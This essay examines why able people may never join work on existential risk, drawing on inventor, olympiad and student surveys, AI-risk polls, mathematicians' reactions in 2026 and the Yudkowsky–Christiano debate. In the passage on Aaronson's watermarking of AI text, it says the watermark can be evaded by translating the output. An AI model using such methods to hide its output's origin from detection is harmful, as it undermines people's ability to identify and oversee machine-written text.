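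Place clearly mattered, but part of the apparent effect of a good student group must come from selective admissions. An equally able student at a university with neither advantage would have had fewer chances, and we can't tell from the survey how many such students there were.

### Inventors and mathematicians

No one has followed a large group of people from before they heard of existential risk, but economists have done something similar for inventors. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked American patent records from 1996 to 2014 with tax returns to trace 1.2 million inventors back to their families and home towns. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

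Some of that gap could reflect ability. To check, the economists used school records for 2.5 million New York City children. Mathematics scores at about age eight predicted who would later hold patents, but they accounted for less than a third of the gap between children from rich and poor families. Scores at about 13 accounted for half, perhaps because the poorer children had fallen behind by then. NBER's *Nature Versus Nurture*, a summary of the research, reports that differences in ability at birth explain only an estimated 5.7% of the gap. That figure concerns differences between groups of children, so inventive ability could still be very rare within every group.

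People tend to patent in the fields they were exposed to as children. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to hold computer patents, while those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. The pattern held across 445 narrow kinds of technology. A child whose parents held a patent in amplifiers was much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas. Girls tended to patent in the same fields as the women inventors in their area, and boys in the same fields as the men. Genes or good schools seem unlikely to produce a gift for amplifiers in particular, so Bell and colleagues conclude that contact with inventors has a causal effect.

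They estimate that moving a child from a place with relatively few inventors, like New Orleans, to one like Austin would raise the child's probability of becoming an inventor by at least 17% and perhaps by 50%. These are relative increases, so a child whose chance was 1 in a thousand would have a chance of at most 1.5 in a thousand after the move.

The few women and people from poor families who became inventors had patents that were no more influential, on average, than those of other inventors. If only the most talented of them had made it, their patents should have been more influential. They were also as scarce among star inventors as among inventors in general. The economists conclude that many "lost Einsteins" would have invented important things had they met inventors as children. They admit that the same result could occur if obstacles also made these people less productive once they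 had become inventors.

This is good evidence that able people can miss a line of work because nobody near them does it. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is for existential risk. Growing up among engineers gives someone years of skills, role models and internships, whereas many people first learn about existential risk at 20 from a website they could have read anywhere. The internet should make location less important for hearing about the problem, but it may make less difference to the later steps, where the Harvard students got most of their help.

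Even among people who have already discovered mathematics and proved very good at it, the likelihood of pursuing it further varies with the country they come from. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Each extra point in the contest, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the likelihood of a doctorate, so coming from a low-income country was associated with about the same drop as scoring 16 points lower.

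These teenagers had already been exposed to mathematics, so the study bears on conversion and absorption. Their disadvantage followed national income, so it wasn't random bad luck. The reasons remain uncertain. Agarwal and Gaule suggest weaker universities and the need to earn money, but also consider that some contestants may have trained harder for the same score or cared less about mathematics for its own sake. They looked for medallists from poorer countries in other academic fields and in visible industry jobs, and did not find more of them there. Existential risk organisations that recruit mainly in Britain and California could easily lose people in the same way, including those who already know the arguments.

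### Do driven people make their own luck?

Unplanned events seem to be normal in careers of every kind. *The role of chance events in career decision making* (Bright, Pryor and Harpham, 2005) reports a survey of 772 school and university students about what had influenced their choices. Hirschi and Valero (2015) cite it as evidence that chance has affected many people's career decisions. In a small survey of 39 life-science graduate students at one American university, 92% reported a chance event during their studies. If nearly everyone has such a story, similar stories from people in existential risk are not evidence that their field depends unusually on luck. These surveys also rely on people's own accounts, which can't show what would have happened otherwise.

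In *Chance events in career development*, people rated both their own experiences and invented scenarios, and connected chance events had more impact than unrelated ones. This fits the Harvard stories rather well. Fewer people experience connected events, as the table showed, but those events may do more to change their careers.

Curious, driven people may also create many of their own opportunities. Someone who reads widely, writes to strangers and goes to conferences might get forty opportunities where a classmate gets ten. If each has a 5% chance of leading to an encounter, that raises the probability of at least one from 40% to 87%. Career counsellors have a similar theory called planned happenstance, which *Chance Events in Graduate Career Success* mentions as one of the few career theories that treat unexpected events as important.

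For some people in the field, their own interests or persistence mattered as well as chance. The memoirist who joined the extropians list in the 1990s thinks the route there probably started on Slashdot, a technology news site, and had something to do with nanobots or cryonics. A person with those interests would surely have ended up somewhere similar. Dave Bernard, one of nine employees who describe their careers for Open Philanthropy (2025), was turned down for three jobs there before getting the fourth. He had earlier been invited to present his research after an exchange on Twitter with the chief executive, which was lucky, but he also kept applying. Hirschi and Valero found that adolescents who had settled on a career were more motivated at work, however many chance events they reported.

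But drive doesn't help much if someone doesn't know where to apply it. Nadeau cared about the future of AI as a teenager but didn't know the field existed. The physicist had read about alignment for most of a decade but believed it had no place for ordinary scientists. The results for star inventors also count against the idea that the best people always find their way into a field.

Better data could settle much of this. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents whether another event would have had a similar effect if the events most important to them had never happened, but its public write-up gives no totals for the answers. Even the totals would only reflect respondents' guesses about what would have happened.

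A workshop with twice as many good applicants as places could give a firmer answer by drawing names at random and following everyone for ten years. If driven people find their way into the field anyway, those who lost the draw should catch up, and the workshop will only have saved the winners time. If more winners than losers are still working in the field after ten years, chance helped decide who joined. This would only test the role of chance after people discover the field, because anyone who applies to such a workshop has already found it.

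To test how much first exposure depends on chance, researchers need a list of able people drawn up before any of them had heard of existential risk, such as the olympiad records. They could compare contestants who went to the same university shortly before and shortly after it got a student group on AI safety, and count how many from each set were working on existential risk by the age of 35. Similar numbers would suggest that these people eventually find the field on their own. If far more came from the later set, and interest in AI had not grown much in between, the earlier contestants probably missed the field only because they reached university too early to meet the right people.

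## How many suitable people have not been reached?

A quicker way to look for people the field has missed is to explain the idea to strangers and count how many like it but had never heard of it. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis did this at New York University in April 2022. They advertised a survey of student values, paid $20 for about 20 minutes' work and recruited 1,045 students in two days. After dropping 107 who had rushed or failed an attention check, they had 938.

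Before effective altruism (EA) was explained to them, almost 41% of the students said they had heard of it, but only 7.4% of the whole sample could explain it in writing. Another 10.6% gave answers too vague to show whether they knew or were guessing. One of the wrong answers defined altruism as selflessness and added that it was "seen a lot in animals". Yet 14.7% described themselves as members of the EA community, about twice as many as could explain what EA was.

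The students then read a one-page introduction. A quarter of them agreed with it fairly strongly, meaning 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Because it is easy to agree with a short introduction, the survey also used a stricter measure. To count as very sympathetic, students had to score at least 5 on agreement, on interest in learning more, and on two psychological scales, one for how widely they cared about others and one for how much they wanted help to go where it does the most good. Of the 83 students (8.8%) who met this standard, only 12 had been able to explain EA. The other 71 were about 7.5% of the sample, which would be some 3,800 of NYU's 50,000 students.

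This estimate is a little high, because 13 of the 71 had given one of the vague answers and may have come across EA before. Without them, it falls to about 3,100. Between 14% and 30% of the very sympathetic students had therefore already come across EA. If the rest joined at the same rate, reaching all of them would multiply the number of recruits from NYU by three to seven. That puts NYU between the imaginary Worlds A and B, where full outreach multiplied the workforce by two and twenty respectively.

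The sample was somewhat flawed, because two thirds of the students came through a link from another participant and science and engineering students were slightly overrepresented. NYU may also be unusual. The Global Challenges Project, which supports student groups, surveyed about 100 students in person at each of several universities, and found that 17% knew of EA at Stanford, 16% at Brown, 13% at the London School of Economics, 6% at Chicago and 3% at Columbia. With samples of this size, the difference between Stanford and Brown could easily be chance, but the difference between Stanford and Columbia is very unlikely to be. Even at Stanford, which has one of the most influential student groups, about five in six students did not know of EA.

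### Sympathetic students and able students

None of this shows how many of the 3,800 could do the work, because the survey's only measure of ability was students' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students with higher scores were no more likely to agree with EA, and the very sympathetic group had roughly the same scores as everyone else. If a job needed someone from the top tenth of NYU students, perhaps 380 of the 3,800 would qualify.

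However, higher scorers were somewhat more likely to know about EA already. The correlation was weak (0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation), but it means the true number of able, sympathetic students whom EA had not reached is probably a bit lower than 380.

But people can work on existential risk without caring about EA, as many virologists do. The students also read a short text on existential risk, and 25.7% agreed fairly strongly that reducing it is among the most important global problems. That is nearly three times as many as passed the test for sympathy with EA. A count of EA sympathisers may therefore leave out many people who would be willing to work on pandemics or nuclear war.

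The argument about AI did less well, with only 19.2% of students finding it highly plausible. Students with higher SAT scores found it slightly less plausible. That could be chance, since the survey tested dozens of correlations, or clever students may be harder to persuade with a few sentences. Reducing risks from AI was also the least popular of the seven careers listed, and fighting extreme poverty was the most popular, though computer science students were keener on AI work than most. The survey took place seven months before ChatGPT came out, and the same students might answer differently today.

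### Agreeing and doing something about it

Just over half of the students (51.3%) put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% or more. Yet 47.9% of this group, about a quarter of the whole sample, did not call reducing existential risk a global priority. That figure includes students who were neutral.

Perhaps some of them didn't really believe their own numbers. The median answer was 15%, suspiciously close to the one-in-six estimate in the text they had just read. Others may have thought that nobody could do much about extinction, or cared more about people who are suffering now. Caviola and colleagues did not find out which, and listed this as a question for future research.

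Far fewer students did anything than said they would:

| What students said or did | Share of the 938 |
|---|---|
| Could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities | 62.8% |
| Could imagine changing career to do the most good | 42.9% |
| Said they wanted a newsletter about EA | 27.0% |
| Clicked on the link to get it | 2.3% |
| Signed up with an NYU address | 0.2% at most |

The last row represents two people. Others may have signed up with a private email address, and a different offer did better, with 5.7% clicking on a link for a free book. 80,000 Hours also gained 17 newsletter subscribers with NYU addresses over the same days. It would be unfair to expect someone to begin a new career right after a questionnaire, since most of the people in the field whose stories we know first needed months or years of talking to friends. But the table does show that what students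 say about their future careers is a very poor forecast of what they will do.

This matters a great deal for the size of the unreached pool. One reader of the results tried to estimate how many students and recent graduates of the top 40 English-speaking universities might become highly engaged in EA, and guessed that about 1,000 people under 30 already had. The answer depends almost entirely on what share of very sympathetic people would be willing and able to take major action:

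| Share of sympathisers who would act | Potential recruits under 30 | Share already recruited |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,000 | one in 16 |
| 5% | 8,000 | one in 8 |
| 1% | 1,600 | five in 8 |

The reader guessed 5%, with little evidence. If the true figure is 10%, the movement has barely begun to recruit the people who might join. If it is 1%, most of them have already joined, even though six in seven sympathisers at NYU could not say what EA was. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these cases.

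The unreached may also be less likely to act than people who found EA by themselves. Whatever kept them from finding it, such as a lack of curiosity or free time, might also keep them from acting on it. The survey provides some evidence for this. All 12 of the very sympathetic students who already knew EA could imagine changing career for it, compared with 43 of the 71 who didn't. Across all students, agreement with EA's ideas was also more closely tied to willingness to change career among those who knew EA than among those who didn't.

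Judging by clicks, though, the newcomers were just as keen. Of the 115 students who clicked at least one link, 6.9% already knew what EA was, about the same share as in the whole sample. But students who knew EA may already have had the newsletter and the book, and so had less reason to click. Twelve people are also far too few to support a conclusion. It seems fair to assume that people who have not been reached would join at a lower rate, but nobody knows how much lower.

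### Who has really heard of it?

Like the NYU students, Americans in general claim to know far more about effective altruism (EA) than they do. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 American adults in April 2022. About 19% claimed to have heard of EA when they saw it in a long list of terms. The researchers then asked these people to explain it and sorted the answers by hand.

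Under a loose standard, which accepted any answer that probably came from someone who knew the term, 6.7% of adults had heard of effective altruism. The figure was 2.6% under a strict standard, which required a detail that would be hard to guess from the name, such as using evidence to choose between charities.

Even 2.6% is probably too high. The list also contained "gastronomic realism", a philosophical term that almost nobody should know. Only 2.8% of all respondents claimed to know it, compared with 10.4% of those who passed the strict test. Rethink Priorities suspects that some people looked up the definition of EA before writing their answer.

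Awareness was only a little higher among students at the top 50 universities, at 4.1% on the strict standard. People aged 18 to 24 were, if anything, less likely to have heard of EA than those aged 25 to 44. Since the movement is nonetheless young, young people must be more likely to join once they hear of it, perhaps because they have less of a career to give up.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and newspapers wrote at length about its founder's support for EA. This publicity made surprisingly little difference to awareness of EA. When the same researchers repeated their survey in October 2023, 16% of respondents claimed to have heard of EA and between 1% and 3% passed the checks. An ordinary poll from about that time, without such checks, put familiarity at 22%.

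If 2.6% of American adults knew what EA was in 2022, that is nearly seven million people, thousands of times as many as work on AI safety worldwide. Most of them would not be suited to the work, but even then only a tiny fraction of the people who had heard of EA had joined it.

### Have people now heard about extinction from AI?

Since 2022 it has become much easier to hear about existential risk without hearing of EA. Pollsters now regularly ask the public about extinction from AI. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 46% were. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). By the end of September 2026, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac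 University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The questions differ too much to be compared, so the apparent steady rise may not be real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about technology of any kind ending the human race, while more than 80% were concerned about its effects on privacy and misinformation.

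Changes in one company's figures over time are a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Polls like these don't really measure awareness, because the question introduces the idea. The NYU students estimated the chance of extinction within minutes of reading about it. No pollster seems to have asked the public to explain how AI might cause extinction, as people were asked to explain EA in the checks on awareness of it. If people overclaim about AI risk as they did about EA, many of the 73% have an opinion on the claim but couldn't describe the argument for it. Even among AI experts, only about a fifth in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of that argument.

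Still, nearly all Americans who follow the news in late 2026 have probably heard that AI might kill everyone, so the awareness gap for this risk has mostly closed in the United States. The polls provide no comparable evidence about engineered pandemics, and a talented biologist may well never have encountered the idea that one could end humanity.

Many people now tell pollsters they agree as well, but the voters Jain describes did not treat the danger as urgent. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without listing it. About 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of the 6% must have had other worries about AI, such as jobs. People who think extinction likely may still leave AI off a list of two issues when they also have rent and medical bills to think about. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until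 voters see its effects in their own lives.

The public's fears also differ somewhat from the field's. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The field works on both problems, but it differs from ordinary work on crime and security mainly in working on the second. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found growing concern among younger adults that AI will take jobs.

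Most people have heard the claim and may agree with it, but they seem not to have spent the few hours needed to decide whether it is true and what they would do if it were. In the terms of the workforce model, they have heard of the problem without being exposed to it. Polls of the general public can't establish whether this is also true of the people the field most wants, because they are a tiny part of any sample. In YouGov's survey, people who have worked in the technology industry were hardly more worried than everyone else (43%, against 41%), but few of them are researchers.

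### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are a useful test because they must have noticed AI, which has been solving their most famous problems this year. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) found grief and anger in the profession by early October. Eminent mathematicians may or may not be good at safety research, but they are certainly able, and many are thinking about what else to do with their lives. If hearing about powerful AI were enough to make people examine the risk of extinction, mathematicians should have examined it by now.

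*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by an academic mathematician, describes leading colleagues who have run research groups for decades and are now going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes". The doom in the title is mostly mathematicians' fear of losing their jobs. A year earlier, when the mathematician tried to explain *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, colleagues stared in disbelief. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked what they should do.

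Personal conversations worked better. The mathematician had made the case to colleagues and students whenever the subject came up, and thought that about 20 of them had come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. If so, these people first looked at the argument properly when someone they trusted brought it up, and had not already examined and rejected it. The mathematician doubted that this would work on distant acquaintances, because the conversations required a good deal of trust and some insistence on staying with an uncomfortable subject.

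The post is only one person's account, and it gives no count of how many colleagues went to OpenAI or how many of them were asked about their reasons. Friends may also name a figure above 5% to be polite, and the post doesn't mention any of the 20 changing jobs. At NYU, a large share of the students who gave much higher figures still did not call the problem a priority.

Jacob Tsimerman moved to OpenAI to work on AI safety, so a move there does not show that someone has ignored the danger. According to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a company that builds AI. The post names Tsimerman as the only other academic mathematician its writer knew of who wrote about the danger. Gowers has since joined them, but they are still very few in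 a profession of many thousands.

If the account is right about the others, failing to reach them could do more harm than the workforce model implies, because the model counts someone who never comes across the problem only as one fewer worker. A brilliant mathematician who joins an AI company without thinking about the risk may help to build dangerous systems sooner. The post's main aim was therefore to get such people to consider staying away from the leading companies. Recruiting them to safety research was "more of a stretch goal". Tsimerman has considered the question and evidently disagrees about the companies.

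Better numbers exist for younger mathematicians, though they concern careers and not extinction. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, started a questionnaire for their department because they planned to write to its leadership about the problems AI was causing. It spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs replied. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to stay, and 77% said they felt less motivated to do research.

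Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* likewise reports that far more respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI (81%) than had decided to (8%). The survey was voluntary, so it may have attracted the most unhappy people. But it also came before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which is unlikely to have made anyone more optimistic about their prospects.

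凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, describes worries about permanent posts, research money moving to AI companies, and colleagues who might use AI to finish a problem first, but it doesn't mention extinction. This is weak evidence that young mathematicians don't think about extinction, since people answering a questionnaire about their working lives would naturally write about work. The causes mathematicians choose to campaign on are better evidence. In September more than 20 Fields Medallists published a declaration on AI in mathematics that warned companies against treating unsolved problems as mere benchmarks for their models, and over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days.

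Mathematicians have heard about AI, and a large share of the younger ones are open to leaving. The few reports of somebody explaining the risk to them in person suggest that at least some take it seriously. On this evidence, the main gap among mathematicians is engagement. Being sure would take a survey that asked them to set out the argument that AI could cause extinction and then say whether they accept it, and nobody has published one.

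Engagement alone may not bring these young mathematicians into the field, since work such as testing chatbots for bad behaviour may not appeal to them. According to 凤凰网, most said they chose mathematics to understand a subject deeply and to create or enjoy beauty, and solving problems came only third. More than half would leave the profession if the only work left were explaining proofs that machines had found.

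Some replies to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* offered more mathematical work, including a new public collection of open problems in AI safety, arranged in eight research agendas. Other commenters, including a working mathematician, thought many of the problems in this area were too vague or too hard to make progress on. One commenter suggested that people find it hard to admit a problem is real when they see no way to work on it. The mathematician who wrote the post admitted having no good answer for colleagues who asked what they should do.

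## Is the ability itself rare?

If every mathematician in the world took extinction from AI seriously tomorrow, very few of them might be able to do anything useful about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, believes roughly this. He makes his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a 43-point argument that AI far more capable than humans will probably kill everyone, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found.

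In point 40, Yudkowsky considers people with a record of genius in other fields. They tend to come from fields with quick feedback, such as mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't, and he doubts that they would do as well without that feedback. He adds that they chose fields where their talent would be visible, which may not be the fields that most needed it. He also argues that whatever ability alignment research requires is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it. He concludes that paying such people $5 million each would achieve little, and that funders could not tell their good work from their bad.

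In point 41, Yudkowsky sets a stricter test: a core alignment researcher must be able to write such a list "from scratch without anybody else prompting you", and reading it and agreeing with it is not enough. He says he worked these things out without being prompted by anyone else's argument, and he finds it hard to hope for much from people who waited for one. After his 21 years in the field, nobody else had published an equivalent list.

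Taken literally, this would make outreach almost useless for finding core researchers. It would rule out anyone who needed a friend, a book or a course to persuade them, which includes most of the people whose routes into the field we know.

But Yudkowsky qualifies this. He concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person. He also allows that somebody may have known everything on the list but been unable to write it up clearly. In his description of a world that survives, half the people going into string theory switched to alignment and made real progress. Presumably those physicists are no cleverer than ours. If so, even Yudkowsky thinks part of the shortage comes from what able people choose to work on.

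### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano left quantum computing for AI safety and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he denies that other people's failure to write the list shows they have little to contribute. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric and teaching, which other researchers had no strong reason to prioritize, and that its choice of problems reflects Yudkowsky's own interests. His centre had published a report on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, which by his count described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on the list. About half of the report's difficulties were also on the list, and he thought the other half were, if anything, more important.

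This is a good answer to the claim that only one person can find such problems. It doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, because Christiano had already discussed these matters with him and so didn't start from nothing. But hardly anyone could meet that test now. Someone who read Yudkowsky's work at 19 can never show that they would have reached the same ideas alone, so failing the test doesn't show that they lack the ability.

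One reader of Christiano's reply could think of no other field with such a rule, since nobody expects a scientist working on climate change to have discovered the problem independently. The reader had already written down their own disagreements with Yudkowsky's list but kept them private. Yudkowsky asked why, and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him openly until Christiano did. If so, their silence is poor evidence of what they were able to write.

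Christiano agrees that few researchers are effectively focused on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk, and that many projects miss the main difficulties. He thinks this is because people drift towards whatever research is easiest to make progress on, and because few care much about the long-term future. Either could lead able people to work on the wrong thing, but he does not show that the ability is common.

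Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most deeply about feedback. Both think humanity must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but Yudkowsky concludes that researchers will get little useful warning of their mistakes before then, whereas Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. The work needs many people with ordinary research skills if Christiano is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, it needs people who can see errors that no experiment has revealed, and there may be very few of them.

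The answer may also have changed over time. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, argues that science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory to show people when they are wrong. In his slides for the talk *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he says that alignment had neither until very recently. A good experimentalist could have done little in 2005, when there was nothing to experiment on, but can do a great deal with today's models. So the number of people with the right ability can grow without anyone becoming more talented. Yudkowsky's worry remains, though, because a method that works on a weak system may fail on a much stronger one.

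Even if he is right, his argument covers only part of the field. METR, for example, needs people to measure what AI models can do, and most of them do not have to start a new science. The argument also does not cover biosecurity or arms control, which have had trained specialists for decades.

### Has anyone asked Terence Tao?

One way to test the scarcity explanation would be to hire some of the most gifted people alive and see what they produced. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the person mentioned most often.

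In 2022, readers of LessWrong asked why MIRI did not do this if it had more money than it could spend. Some thought it had barely tried to recruit anyone. It advised would-be research fellows to attend one of its workshops before applying, which is a lot to ask of someone who already has a good job. Defenders replied that money buys research easily only when the buyer can measure the result. If an experienced researcher needs a week to judge a newcomer's report, each new hire uses up experienced researchers' time, which is already the scarcest. A former MIRI recruiter also blamed a lack of managers.

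Yudkowsky said MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But advisers had always told him that people at that level can't be paid to work on something that doesn't interest them, and he said MIRI had confirmed this at length with university professors.

A LessWrong user called P. collected these remarks and noticed that they did not include an actual invitation. P. drafted an email to Tao and gave readers a few weeks to object. They objected mainly to the tone. In the draft, P. told Tao that the problem was very important but gave him no reason to trust P.'s judgement, and relied on prominent people's names instead of offering anything interesting to think about. Several readers suggested approaching Tao through someone he knew. P. then heard that a person with better chances was about to contact him, and dropped the plan. A reader later asked what had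 happened, but nobody in the discussion had any news.

Tao had at least heard about the subject. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a podcast in 2022 that he had talked to Tao about it. Hassabis wanted the world's best scientists to work together on safety once AI came close to a dangerous level. P. drafted an email to Hassabis too, pointing out that rival companies were unlikely to stop while his team got started.

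The most detailed proposal came from Colbourn (2023), whose *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* suggests a prestigious, invitation-only fellowship that might pay $5 million for a year's work. Leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted, and those people would start with a two-week retreat to see whether the problem interested them. Colbourn quotes Yudkowsky's warning about exactly this plan and replies that the warning may be true, but that somebody should find out whether it is.

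Colbourn also lists ways that recruiting brilliant people could go wrong. They might produce clever work that has nothing to do with extinction but that everyone else feels obliged to read. They might decide that building powerful AI is more fun or more profitable than making it safe. Winners of the biggest prizes are also often past the age when they would most easily change fields.

Colbourn privately approached several people and organisations, but none would fund even the retreat. Colbourn thinks a general aversion to risk put them off. By the time the proposal appeared, the collapse of FTX had made huge payments look distasteful, and Colbourn had come to think that a worldwide halt to the development of such AI was more urgent.

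Some mathematicians do change jobs for money. Colbourn mentions that Huawei has recruited four Fields Medalists and that the number theorist Abhinav Kumar left academia for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. But the Huawei recruits kept working on subjects close to their earlier research, so they fit the advisers' rule fairly well.

One reader of the proposal, who had a master's degree in computer science from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000. A funder could hire 20 such people for the $5 million that one fellow would cost. The fellowship is the better purchase only if an eminent recruit is worth more than 20 competent ones. Some people who believe the ability is scarce would readily accept that, but they would also have to believe, contrary to Yudkowsky, that eminence in mathematics is a good sign of the ability.

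This debate provides almost no evidence about ability, because nobody reported running the experiment. A refusal from Tao would show that he preferred his own work, not that he was bad at alignment. A few mathematicians of that rank have since become involved without any such fellowship, including Jacob Tsimerman in 2026, but it is much too early to judge their results.

### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

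Aaronson, an eminent recruit, writes in *OpenAI!* (2022) that he had known about Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005. He had kept his distance from the subject because, even if the danger was real, he could not see what anyone could usefully do about it so early.

Then several readers of Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that, more than money, he needed a technical question he might be able to answer, because he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin, later extended to two, and worked mostly from home while spending 30% of his time on his quantum computing centre.

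Aaronson is not a typical academic. His former student Christiano had brought ideas from computational complexity, Aaronson's own subject, into AI safety. GPT-3 and other new systems had also made the danger look much less like science fiction. Still, Aaronson had known about the problem for about 17 years before a direct question, followed by a concrete offer, persuaded him to work on it, and nobody had to spend $5 million to get his attention.

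Aaronson's best-known result is a way to watermark text written by AI. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. His method replaces some of the randomness with numbers from a secret formula. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing is no worse, but anyone who knows the formula can recognise the text with more than 99.9% confidence. A student could still evade the watermark, for example by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translator.

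In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, Aaronson reports that OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind uses something very similar. He admits that after a few years he has no systematic answer to what theoretical computer science can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where it has helped or might help. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which kinds of neural network one of Christiano's open questions makes sense for, but they have not answered the question.

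Yudkowsky could fairly say that he predicted this. Aaronson, an outstanding theorist, spent years on the subject, and his best-known result, on watermarking, helps to identify AI-written text but would do little to stop a superintelligence. Colleagues in alignment have told Aaronson much the same. He answers that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether one can mark everything an AI produces in a way that nobody can remove.

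By ordinary research standards, it went rather well. He found a problem that suited him, other theorists developed his solution further, and he now has a grant to build a group at Texas. Part of the disappointment was outside his control, because OpenAI's decision not to use the watermark was commercial. The company also broke up the team he had joined, as he describes in *Openness on OpenAI*, after Leike and the team's other leader resigned in 2024.

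One person's record can't settle whether talent transfers, but his account does point to a different shortage, of suitable problems. His group at Texas is advertising for problems as well as for people. He says the main difficulty is that nearly all the recent progress in alignment has come from experiments, while he and his students are theorists. An outside observer can't tell whether someone in that position lacks ability or only a suitable problem.

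### How rare is a rare combination?

People who think the ability is rare often say that intelligence alone is not enough. A researcher might also need independence of mind, persistence, good judgement about which problems matter, and skill at explaining ideas. The combination could be very rare even if each of these is fairly common.

Suppose that the work needs five traits, that one person in ten has enough of each, and that the traits are independent, so that having one makes a person no more likely to have another. The share of people with all five is:

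1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

In a pool of 10 million people, that is 100. How strongly this supports scarcity depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure. If one person in five has enough of each trait, the share is 1 in 3,125, and the same pool contains 3,200 suitable people, because doubling the share for each of the five traits multiplies the result by 32. Nobody knows these shares for alignment research accurately enough to tell one in ten from one in five.

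Whether the traits are independent matters even more. If people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, far more people will have all five. The table shows how many people in a pool of 10 million would have all five if each trait followed a bell curve and every pair had the same correlation. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 means that the traits always go together.

| Required level on each trait | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
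|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 100 | about 13,500 | about 60,000 |
| Top fifth | 3,200 | about 83,000 | about 240,000 |

A modest correlation of 0.3, at which one trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in another, raises the estimate from 100 people to more than 13,000. An argument that multiplies five small numbers as if the traits were independent can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

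In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits that predict success at work: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Earlier research had found almost no correlation between intelligence and the other two, but a correlation of 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 2.3% of people are at least two standard deviations above average on any one trait, which is roughly equivalent to an IQ of 130 or higher. With the correlations from earlier research, 85 people in a million would reach that level on all three traits, compared with 12 in a million if the traits were independent.

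Gignac suggests that employers may overestimate how many outstanding all-round candidates exist. The warning is fair for an employer choosing from 200 applicants, who will almost certainly not see one. But 85 in a million is still about 680,000 people in a world of 8 billion, so employers can learn very little about the size of the pool from their own hiring.

Some traits may also work against each other, which would leave fewer suitable people than in the first column. Yudkowsky's point about geniuses is partly an example, because someone who enjoys the clear answers of mathematics may dislike a field that has none. Each added requirement also shrinks the pool, so anyone can make the ability seem rare by listing more requirements.

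People hiring for work on existential risk naturally require some things that are not abilities, such as being willing to leave a good career, already caring about extinction and being free to move to California. If one in ten able people meets each of these three conditions, and the conditions are independent, only one able person in a thousand looks suitable. A recruiter would see a shortage of talent, although offering remote work and having a good conversation with candidates might fix much of it.

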